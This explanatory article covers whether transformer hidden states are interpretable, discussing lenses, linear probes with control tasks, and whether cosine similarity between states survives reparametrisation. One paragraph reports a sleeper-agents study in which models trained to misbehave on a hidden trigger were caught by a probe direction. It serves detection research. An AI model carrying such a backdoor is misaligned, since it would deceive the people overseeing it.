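# Are neural network hidden states interpretable, and what makes two of them similar?

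## What hidden states are and why they are called opaque

A neural network receives its input as numbers, each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before it, and the last layer's numbers determine the output. A hidden state, also called an activation, is the vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the network computes at one of the layers in between. "Hidden" means only that the vector is neither input nor output, and anyone with a copy of the network can print it.

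A hidden state is easier to print out than to understand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the effort to understand hidden states back to the 1980s. By 1991 Jeffrey Elman was following the hidden states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Researchers since then have kept asking two questions. Can a person find out what a hidden state means? When are two hidden states alike? The second question depends on the first more than it seems to, because two states can only be alike in some respect, and somebody has to choose which one.

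### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other large language models. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give such a model the words "Thanks for all the" and ask how likely "fish" is to come next.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. In the textbook's example, the four numbers are 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Each number selects one row of a table called the embedding matrix, and that row is the token's embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each, as the blogger nostalgebraist explained in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The simplest designs then add to each embedding a second vector that encodes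 the token's position in the text.

The result is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention block computes an update from the vectors at this position and all earlier ones. Its feedforward block, or MLP, computes an update from this position alone. Neither block overwrites anything, so the hidden state after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

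state after layer ℓ = embedding + all attention updates so far + all MLP updates so far

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so it is how the vector at "the" comes to contain information about "Thanks". In a language model, each hidden state belongs to one layer and one token position. GPT-2's largest version has 48 layers, so four tokens produce 192 hidden states, which contain 307,200 numbers in total.

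After the last layer, the model normalises the state above "the" by subtracting the average of its numbers and dividing by their spread. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. (People also call a single row an unembedding. In many models the matrix is the embedding table used in reverse.) Each row yields one score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, including one for "fish", by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. Jurafsky and Martin note that the residual stream usually represents the current token in the early layers and the following token in the last ones.

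### Length, distance and angle

People compare such vectors mainly using four quantities, which can be illustrated in two dimensions. Let a = (3, 4), b = (6, 8) and c = (4, 3).

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so a has length √(9 + 16) = 5, b has length 10 and c has length 5. The dot product of two vectors multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so a·c = 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and a·b = 50. Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between two vectors. It is 5 between a and b, and about 1.41 between a and c. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors. It is 50/(5×10) = 1 for a and b, which point the same way, and 24/(5×5) = 0.96 for a and c.

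So c is closer to a by Euclidean distance, but b is closer by cosine similarity. The rankings differ only because the vectors have different lengths. Among vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so the two rankings are the same.

Whether a hidden state's length should count depends on where it sits in the network. Doubling the last hidden state doesn't change the output probabilities, because the normalisation step removes the change in scale. If a state halfway through the network is doubled, the next block normalises its own input, so its update stays the same size, but the model adds that update to a vector twice as long. Everything the later layers add therefore has less relative effect.

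The dot product is special here because the network itself computes it. The score for "fish" is the dot product of the normalised last state with the "fish" row of the unembedding, and attention uses dot products to determine which earlier positions to draw on.

### The case for opacity

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) express the common view that a model's activations contain a great deal of information about what it is computing, but that the raw numbers are "opaque to a human reader".

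Hidden states are opaque partly because their numbers have no labels. No engineer chose what the 812th entry of a GPT-2 state should stand for; training determined it. In the residual stream, that entry may not stand for anything. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation there singles out the individual axes, so a meaningful direction may lie at any angle to them. Inside an MLP block the axes matter, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Researchers call those entries neurons, and for a while they hoped to interpret them one by one.

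A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with directions that are not all at right angles. For example, three concepts can share a two-dimensional plane if they are represented by arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. When one concept is present, the state equals its arrow, and the state's dot products with the three arrows are 1, −½ and −½, so the concept is easy to identify. When two concepts are present, the state is the sum of their arrows and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the signal for each present concept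 is only half as strong. The scheme therefore works as long as few concepts occur together. A space with 1,600 dimensions has room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, so the concepts interfere less with each other.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, and mixed neurons do not prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model's average loss (its prediction error) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first or the second, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the mixed neuron.

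Hidden states are also opaque because so many are possible. If each of the 1,600 numbers could only be high or low, the number of possible states would have 482 digits. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to understand, search or enumerate such a space unless it could be broken into independent components. They looked for these components with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

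These researchers call hidden states opaque as raw numbers, or opaque until somebody decomposes them, and all of them are building tools to make them less opaque. Barez and colleagues make a stronger claim in their survey, where they allow that a network may use concepts for which humans have no words. Even a perfect decomposition would leave those concepts unnamed. How common they are is unknown, since most research looks for concepts people already have.

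### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Much of the disagreement comes from using "interpretable" in three senses. It can mean that some procedure can recover information from the hidden state, that a person can read the state, or that the reading identifies what the network actually uses to produce its output.

When a language model has read "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", not "is". If the hidden state at "cabinet" differs systematically from the one after "The key to the cabinet", some procedure can tell the two apart and recover that the subject is plural. A person still can't see this by looking at the 1,600 numbers that make up the hidden state.

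Suppose a researcher finds a direction w whose dot product with the state is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. A person can then tell from a single number whether the subject is plural. But the network may never use the copy of the plural above "cabinet". A later attention block could take the plural directly from the position of "keys", and the copy would then be a leftover of earlier processing.

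One way to check, called amnesic probing, is to remove the plural information from the hidden state and see whether the output changes. The researcher replaces the state h with h − ((h·w)/|w|²)w, where |w| is the length of w. This removes the part of h that lies along w and keeps the rest. For example, with w = (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). If the probability of "are" drops, the network was probably using that direction, though an imprecise deletion can also damage other information. If the probability doesn't change, the test is inconclusive, because the network may be using another copy of the information.

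### Reading states with the model's own vocabulary

The last layer's hidden state has always been readable, contrary to the view that hidden states are opaque. It affects the next token only through a list of scores, one for each token, and each score is labelled with a word or a piece of one. A person can therefore read the same list the network uses. So the open question is how far below the last layer hidden states remain readable.

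*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) gives an argument that hidden states must be at least partly interpretable. A problem that takes several steps in sequence produces intermediate results, which have to be in the residual stream because it is the bottleneck between layers. If networks represent concepts as directions, these results are directions too, and researchers can hope to find them. It is hard to dispute that the residual stream contains the intermediate results. The claim that they are directions depends on the linear representation hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues list enough counterexamples to treat that hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and not in others.

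The logit lens, which nostalgebraist described in 2020, is a simple way to try to interpret a hidden state. It takes the state after a middle layer, skips the remaining layers, normalises the state, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix and applies softmax to get a probability for each token. Listing the most probable tokens at every layer shows how the prediction forms.

On GPT-2 the guesses were often sensible, though those from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. When the input was the GPT-3 paper's abstract up to "an aut", the top guess at some layers was "oreceptor", before later layers gave the correct "oregressive". The lens also missed some information. In a passage that should have led the model to repeat the word "plasma", the word appeared only in the very last layers, though it must have been available somewhere in the model throughout.

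The same post contains the best objection to the method. A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer, and the lens would then produce only gibberish. GPT-2 seems to avoid this because each layer only adds to the stream and because training penalises large weights, which favours small changes spread over many layers. Other models may not share these properties, so the lens may not work on them.

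The logit lens does not always give interpretable results. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023), it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and it also failed on a model called BLOOM. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed the tuned lens, which uses a trained matrix and offset for each layer to convert the hidden state into the last layer's format before applying the unembedding. Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it is biased towards showing the final answer early, and Barez and colleagues report that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

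The current successor is the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It replaces the trained correction with a measurement of how much a small change in a hidden state changes the final states at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, though neither word appears in the prompt or the answer. The lens names only concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. A forum post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), reports that the older logit lens outperformed it at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. The logit lens already worked well on GPT-2, which left less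 to correct, but the result suggests that the newer lens may not be better everywhere.

The logit lens and the tuned lens make hidden states readable as words. Each word is at most information that someone can recover from the state, and finding out whether later layers use it requires an intervention.

### Linear probes, and what the probe itself knows

A lens outputs only tokens, but a researcher can train a linear probe to predict a property of their choice, such as whether a word is a noun. The researcher runs many sentences through the network, stores each word's hidden state at one layer, and labels each word for that property. The network's weights stay fixed while a small classifier learns to predict the label from the state. The classifier computes Wh + b, where h is the state and W and b are the only trained parameters, and picks the label with the highest score. Each row of W is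 a direction, so the probe takes dot products, just as the unembedding does. The researcher then tests the probe on words that were not used in training. High accuracy means that the state contains the property in a form simple enough for a dot product to detect.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes under that name and found that, in the networks they examined, the deeper the layer, the better it separated the classes. Over the next few years, researchers used probes to find many properties in language models.

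But a probe is itself a trained model, and it may have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a hidden state preserves everything about the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe's accuracy is then no evidence of how the network organises its information.

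Their test trains the same kind of probe on two tasks. The first is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns one of 45 tags to each word. The second is a control task, which assigns a random tag to each distinct word in the vocabulary and uses that tag wherever the word occurs, so "walk" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags don't reflect grammar, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

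Hewitt and Liang ran this on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that predates the big transformers. On its first layer they got these percentages:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored about the same on the real task. But the large one memorised almost everything on the control task, so its score of 97.3 on the real task is poor evidence about ELMo. The layers also compare differently once selectivity is considered. A linear probe scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and knowing the word helps a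 lot in predicting its part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it one fixed tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where the test gave a misleading result. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other checks suggested the opposite. The states contain word identity, so part of a probe's success on random labels can come from them, whereas the test implicitly attributes all of it to the probe.

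These results come from models nobody would deploy today, but researchers still use the test. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds its control task with the 2019 method, and Barez and colleagues recommend a control-task baseline for any probing study. Researchers do not consistently follow that advice. Many now skip classifier training and use the difference between two averages as their direction, for instance the average state on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) criticizes this work as less rigorous than the older probing literature, and runs two controls, one with random labels and one with random directions.

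A signal recovered from hidden states can be a useful warning even if no one knows whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The researchers took the difference between average hidden states on a few yes-or-no exchanges about doing something dangerous, and used it to score new inputs. An input with the trigger scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

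### Three ways to call two states similar

The hidden state above "the" in "Thanks for all the" can be compared with the one above "your" in "Many thanks for all your" by geometry, by effect on the output, or by reconstruction. Comparing them by geometry, with cosine similarity or Euclidean distance, requires only the two vectors. To compare them by effect, one can replace one state with the other, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. Comparison by reconstruction is based on what a procedure can recover from each state, which might be the input text, some other target text, or the state itself. In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, one language model describes a state in words and another rebuilds the state from the description.

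Even in the simplest case, two hidden states can be far apart and still produce the same output. Doubling the last hidden state moves it by a Euclidean distance equal to its original length but doesn't change the output, because the normalisation step removes differences in length. Cosine similarity correctly treats the two vectors as equivalent, but only because it happens to ignore length too.

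## Why a network's function does not fix the cosine similarity of its states

A well-known argument against cosine similarity relies on reparametrisations, which are changes to a network's weights that alter its hidden states but leave its output the same for every input. Some of these changes also alter the cosine similarity between states, although doubling the last hidden state before the final normalisation step does not, because it leaves every angle the same. Two networks can therefore compute exactly the same function and still have different cosine similarities between their states, so the function a network computes doesn't determine which of its states count as similar.

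The argument is valid, but its second premise is true only for some architectures and, within a transformer, only for some vectors.

### A stretch that the next layer undoes

Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, and two inputs produce the states (1, 1) and (1, −1). The dot product of these states is 0, so their cosine similarity is 0. The next layer computes 3 times the first number plus 2 times the second, which gives 5 for the first input and 1 for the second.

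If we multiply the weights that produce the first number by 10, the states become (10, 1) and (10, −1). If we also divide the next layer's first weight by 10, to 0.3, the outputs are 0.3×10 + 2 = 5 and 0.3×10 − 2 = 1, as before. But the cosine is now (100 − 1)/101 = 99/101, or about 0.98. If we make these changes for the second number instead, the states are (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the cosine is about −0.98. The network can therefore compute the same function whether the two states are almost parallel, at right angles, or almost opposite.

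In general, a reparametrisation of this kind multiplies every state h by an invertible matrix D and replaces the next layer's weights W with WD⁻¹. The next layer still computes WD⁻¹Dh = Wh, but the dot product of two states u and v changes from uᵀv to uᵀ(DᵀD)v. All cosines stay the same only if DᵀD is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that D is a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform scaling.

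A nonlinear function between the layers limits the choice of D. Many simple networks use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list the changes that preserve such a network's function. One is to multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The output stays the same because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), and the same holds for any positive factor. A matrix that mixes neurons generally can't be moved through ReLU in this way, but rescaling single neurons is enough to change cosines.

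### The result for linear models

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024), a paper on recommender systems, made this argument famous. It starts from a table X that records which items each user consumed, with one row per user and one column per item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B are matrices with one row per item and k columns. Each row of B is an item's embedding. A user's embedding is the sum of the rows of A for the items that user consumed, and the predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings.

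There are two common ways to train this model:

first objective: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

second objective: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large values. The first objective depends on A and B only through the product ABᵀ. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, therefore changes neither the predictions nor the training loss, because AD·D⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. But it stretches the item embeddings along each axis by an arbitrary amount, as in the example with (1, 1) and (1, −1).

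The most striking case is full rank, where k equals the number of items. Write X as UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, in which U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ is diagonal with entries σ. The best product ABᵀ is then VSVᵀ, where S is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/(1 + λ/σ²). The objective does not determine how S is divided between A and B, and the division does not change what the model recommends to each user. If all of S goes into A, then B = V. Because V is a square orthogonal matrix, its rows also have length 1 and are at right angles, so every pair of different items has cosine similarity 0, which Steck and colleagues call "quite a bizarre result". If all of S goes into B instead, the cosines between items change, and the cosines between users are those of the raw data.

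The second objective penalises XA and B separately, so stretching one and shrinking the other changes the penalty. The solution is therefore unique up to rotation and the cosines are well defined, though the paper does not establish whether they are the best measure of how similar the items are.

To see the effect on embeddings of ordinary size, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items, with each item randomly assigned to one of 5 clusters. Users picked items according to their preference for each cluster and the item's popularity. The models learned embeddings of 50 numbers. The researchers plotted the cosine similarities between items for three choices of D under the first objective and for the unique solution of the second. The plots look very different, even though the first three belong to models with identical predictions. The researchers compared the plots by eye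 and didn't score how well each one recovers the clusters, so the simulation shows that the similarities are arbitrary but doesn't measure how arbitrary they are. They expected deep networks to have the same problem or a worse one, but they didn't test any.

The paper proposes several remedies. One is to train the model on cosine similarity. Another is to standardise the data, or correct for popularity, before or during training. A third is to compute XABᵀ, where D cancels out, and take cosines there instead of in the embedding space. The paper suggests using the rows of this matrix to represent users. Its columns would represent items, and two items would then be similar if the model predicts that the same people will like them. This method compares items by the model's output, so the choice of internal coordinates doesn't affect the result.

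### The normalisation reply

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) accepts the mathematics but attributes the problem to the training objective. Bouhsine argues that if training forces every item embedding to have length 1, stretching is no longer allowed, because it would move the embeddings off the unit sphere. Normalising after training does not help, because cosine similarity already divides by the lengths. For example, shortening (10, 1) and (10, −1) to length 1 leaves their cosine at 0.98. Bouhsine's theorem is that, among diagonal stretches, only uniform scaling gives the same vector whether one stretches or normalises first.

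His proof that the constraint removes the freedom has a gap, though, because a gain along one axis can offset a loss along another. For example, the vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both have length 1. Multiplying the first axis by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1, since (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out this stretch, because the item's length would change from 1 to √1.5. With many varied items, no stretch can preserve all the lengths, so the reply works in ordinary cases.

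It covers models such as CLIP, which matches images with captions, because their training loss compares normalised vectors. But the standard next-token loss never compares hidden states in the middle of a language model by cosine, and Bouhsine concedes that deep networks without such a constraint are open to the original objection.

### Changing the coordinates of trained networks

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the hidden states of small image classifiers by an invertible matrix D, then used D⁻¹ in the final layer to undo the change. In a two-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, and no output score changed by more than about 0.000015. The cosine similarity between two states, however, changed by 0.13 on average.

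Cain also listed each state's ten nearest neighbours by cosine before and after the change. The number of neighbours on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.72. This means only about one neighbour in six changed, since two lists of ten that share 8.4 members have 11.6 distinct members between them, and 8.4/11.6 = 0.72. The paper describes this as roughly 28% of neighbours changing, which overstates the effect.

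A small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, gave a similar overlap and a smaller average change in cosine, 0.05. Cain then varied the strength of D, measured by the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a ratio of 1, D is a rotation, possibly with a scaling, and the cosines stay the same. At a ratio of 20, the average change was about 0.08, and 37% of states had a different nearest neighbour. The cosine in the toy example rose from 0 to 0.98 at a ratio of only 10, but its two states are unusually sensitive because they agree completely on one axis and differ completely on the other. In these experiments, a change of coordinates left the broad pattern of similarity recognisable but reordered a good part of the fine ranking.

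One possible fix is whitening, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction. In the digits network, the variances along the principal directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening, and all were about 1 afterwards. Multiplying all states by D before whitening them changes the result only by a rotation, so the cosines stay the same. However, the cosines now depend on the sample of inputs used to estimate the variances. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the states hardly vary, whether or not the network uses them.

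These experiments show how much cosines depend on coordinates, which isn't quite the same as how much reparametrisation can change them. If a hidden layer ends in a ReLU, its incoming weights can't reproduce a D that mixes neurons, so D has to be inserted as an extra step. Cain also tested no transformers, and notes that their residual connections and normalisation may restrict the choice of D.

### Unembeddings

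A language model's unembeddings can change without changing its output probabilities. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) shows this for any classifier that, like a language model, ends with one unembedding per label and a softmax. For any two labels with different unembeddings, there is another model that gives the same probabilities for every input but in which those two unembeddings have a cosine similarity of 1, and a third in which they have a cosine similarity of −1.

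The proof adds the same vector v to every unembedding. This changes every score by f·v, where f is the final state that the unembeddings multiply (in a language model, the state after the last normalisation). Adding the same constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. In Nielsen's example, two labels have unembeddings (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), with cosine 0.8. Adding (−0.75, −0.75) gives (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25), which point in opposite directions. Adding (−1.25, −0.25) instead gives (−0.25, 0.25) and (−0.75, 0.75), which point in the same direction. So if the unembeddings of "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.95 in some model, that number alone doesn't explain why the model gives the two words similar probabilities.

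Subtracting the average unembedding first removes the freedom to add v. Nielsen argues that centred cosines can still mislead, and gives a model with five labels as an example. Two of its unembeddings, (−0.9, 0.3) and (−0.9, −0.3), have a cosine of 0.8, yet their labels can never tie for first place, because a third label at (−1, 0) beats them whenever their scores are equal and high. Another pair has a cosine of about −0.6 and can tie for first place. Such cases can also occur when all the unembeddings have length 1. But tying for first place is a demanding test. For the state (−1, 0), the first two labels both score 0.9 and the third scores 1, so all three get nearly the same probability. The centred cosine of 0.8 is therefore a fair guide to how similar the first two labels' probabilities are for that input, though a poor guide to which label wins.

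The extended version, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (Nielsen and Grivas, 2026), shows that in a softmax classifier, the cosines between all the *differences* of unembeddings determine which rankings of the labels the model can produce. Adding v to every unembedding doesn't change these differences, since (a + v) − (b + v) = a − b. In a sigmoid classifier, which decides on each label separately, the cosines between the unembeddings themselves determine which combinations of labels are possible.

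The theorem is about unembeddings and doesn't extend to hidden states. Nielsen points out that adding a vector to all the final states would usually change the probabilities. The probabilities restrict the final states considerably. Two models with the same probabilities must have the same differences between scores, and each difference is the dot product of the final state with a difference of two unembeddings. If the differences between unembeddings span the whole space, these linear equations determine the state. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) builds on this line of proof. It assumes that both the states and the shifted unembeddings span the space, which it calls the diversity condition. Under that condition, the final states of two equivalent models with the same number of dimensions differ only by an invertible linear map. Such a map preserves what a linear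 probe can recover but can change the angles between states.

### Which changes a transformer allows

The argument is much weaker for the residual stream of a modern language model, because of a normalisation step called RMSNorm. Llama and Qwen models apply it whenever a block reads from the stream. RMSNorm divides a state by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned number, its gain. The gains are easy to remove by multiplying them into the weights that come next.

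Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that any rotation Q can be applied to the residual stream of such a model without changing the model's output. We rotate every row of the embedding table, and everything the blocks add to the stream, by Q. We then change each block and the unembedding so that they undo Q on their inputs. All blocks must use the same Q because they add to the same stream. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before, and once Q is undone, each block computes with the same values as before. Q also preserves dot products, so every cosine similarity between residual states stays the same.

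A stretch fails this test. Multiplying the first axis by 10 makes the state (1, 0) ten times as long but leaves the length of (0, 1) unchanged. RMSNorm therefore divides the first state by ten times as much as before and the second by the same amount. A fixed matrix in the next layer's weights can undo the stretch, but it cannot also correct the two states by different factors. A matrix D passes through RMSNorm only if it multiplies the length of every state by the same factor, which again means a rotation or reflection with a uniform scaling. Because general invertible matrices don't pass through, *DOTResize* (2025), a method for shrinking language models, splits each one into an orthogonal part, which does, and a remainder that it absorbs elsewhere. Uniform scaling is harmless too. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), the paper that introduced RMSNorm, shows that rescaling the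 whole input doesn't change the result. The permitted changes of coordinates are therefore exactly the ones that cosine similarity ignores.

Engineers rely on this invariance. SliceGPT rotates the stream so that its least important directions line up with single axes, then deletes those axes. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to prepare models for storage in 4-bit numbers. If the gains stay where they are, fewer changes preserve the network's function. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proved that, unless some entries share the same gains throughout the model, the only such changes are reordering the entries and flipping their signs. These changes also preserve cosines. In Sweeney's tests on Llama, Qwen and other models, random changes of this kind moved the output scores by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error.

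The gains stretch each entry separately, so the cosine between two states just after the gains differs from the cosine just before them. Multiplying the gains into the next weights removes that stretch without changing the output. This changes the cosines between the vectors that a block receives, but not those between states in the residual stream.

The original argument does work for older models such as GPT-2, which use LayerNorm, because LayerNorm also subtracts the average of a state's entries. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this subtraction singles out one direction, the vector whose entries are all 1. Everything that reads from the stream removes the part of the state along this direction, so adding any multiple of the vector doesn't change the output. For example, the states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have cosine −1. Adding 10 to each entry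 gives (11, 9) and (9, 11), whose cosine is 198/202, or about 0.98. LayerNorm subtracts the 10 again, so the output is the same. Anyone who compares GPT-2 states by cosine should therefore subtract each state's own average first.

Inside the blocks there is more freedom:

| Vectors | Change that leaves the output the same | Where the network undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys, without rotary position encoding | Any invertible matrix | In the queries |
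| Keys, with rotary position encoding | A separate rotation and scaling for each pair of entries | In the queries |
| Values | Any invertible matrix | In the attention block's output weights |
| Neurons of a gated MLP | A separate scaling for each neuron | In the MLP's output weights |

Attention compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier one, and only their dot product matters. Multiplying the first entry of every key by 10 and dividing the first entry of every query by 10 leaves all dot products unchanged, but it raises the cosine between the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 0.98, as in the toy example. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of entries by an angle that depends on the token's position, so fewer such changes preserve the dot products. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which considers only rotations, finds that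 each pair can still be rotated separately. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that each pair can also be scaled separately, so the cosines between keys still aren't fixed.

This matters in practice for KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys and uses the cosine similarity between keys to decide which ones. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff performs well, but they argue that two models with identical outputs could discard different tokens. They suggest comparing two keys by how much the attention score would change, on average over the actual queries, if one key replaced the other. With q for a query, the squared distance between keys k₁ and k₂ is the average of (q·(k₁ − k₂))². The matching change to the queries cancels any permitted change to the keys, so this distance is the same in equivalent models.

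The usual argument for the second premise therefore fails for the residual stream of an RMSNorm model. Stretching an axis of the stream can't turn a Llama model's cosine of 0 into an equivalent model's 0.98. This doesn't prove that the function determines the cosines. The proofs cover only changes of coordinates that the whole stream shares, and Sweeney says that his theorem doesn't describe every way two sets of weights could give the same output. A model with a different width or number of layers might also compute the same function with quite different states.

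### If training chose the coordinates

Training favours some sets of weights over others, even when they compute the same function. Many training recipes include weight decay, which penalises large weights. Suppose the squares of a neuron's incoming weights add up to 1, and so do the squares of its outgoing weights, for a total of 2. Stretching the neuron by 10 raises the first sum to 100 and lowers the second to 0.01. The function stays the same, but the penalty on these weights is about fifty times higher, so weight decay discourages this stretch.

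Braun and colleagues studied how much such preferences determine in networks with two linear layers. They first showed that the function alone determines little about the hidden states. In a task where a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy, they found weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden states, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, however, the training data determine all the dot products between hidden states, and hence all the cosines, so the hidden states of these solutions can differ only by rotations and reflections. In the hierarchy task, their similarities reflect a mixture of the input statistics and the hierarchy.

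Minimising the size of the hidden states together with the outgoing weights also fixes the similarities, but at different values, which follow the hierarchy itself. Two reasonable preferences among solutions therefore give different similarities for the same function, so the cosines reflect the training recipe as well as the task.

Resistance to noise in the weights favours such solutions, but good performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs do not. In the linear networks, the solutions that degrade least under weight noise are exactly those with the smallest hidden states and outgoing weights. The researchers found something similar in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. They rescaled or duplicated neurons, or added ones with no effect on the output. The altered networks were just as accurate as the originals, but their accuracy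 fell faster when noise was added to the weights. Resistance to weight noise is therefore a plausible reason for trained networks to have meaningful geometry, though nobody has shown that it explains the geometry of large language models.

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training returns one specific set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the trained model. They add that anyone making a more general claim must show that the geometry is stable across random seeds and training runs, which researchers rarely do. This is a fair demand for claims about how networks in general represent things. Someone monitoring a single deployed model doesn't need to meet it, because that model's weights won't change.

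Even if no one has reparametrised the network, we still need a reason to think that cosine similarity tracks something the model does. Suppose training produces the states (10, 1) and (10, −1), and later layers use only the second number. The states have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but the later layers receive opposite values, 1 and −1.

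## What cosine similarity measures in trained language models

Even in the coordinates that training produced, the cosine similarity between two hidden states tells us little until we know what unrelated pairs in the same model score. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found an average cosine of 0.99 between random pairs of hidden states in Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, so a score of 0.9 in that model is below the average for random pairs. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports averages of only about 0.2 between the last states of different prompts in a Llama and a Mistral model, where 0.9 would be remarkably high.

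### Anisotropy

Unrelated hidden states have high cosine similarity because hidden states tend to point in similar directions, within a narrow cone, instead of spreading out evenly around the origin. This tendency is called anisotropy.

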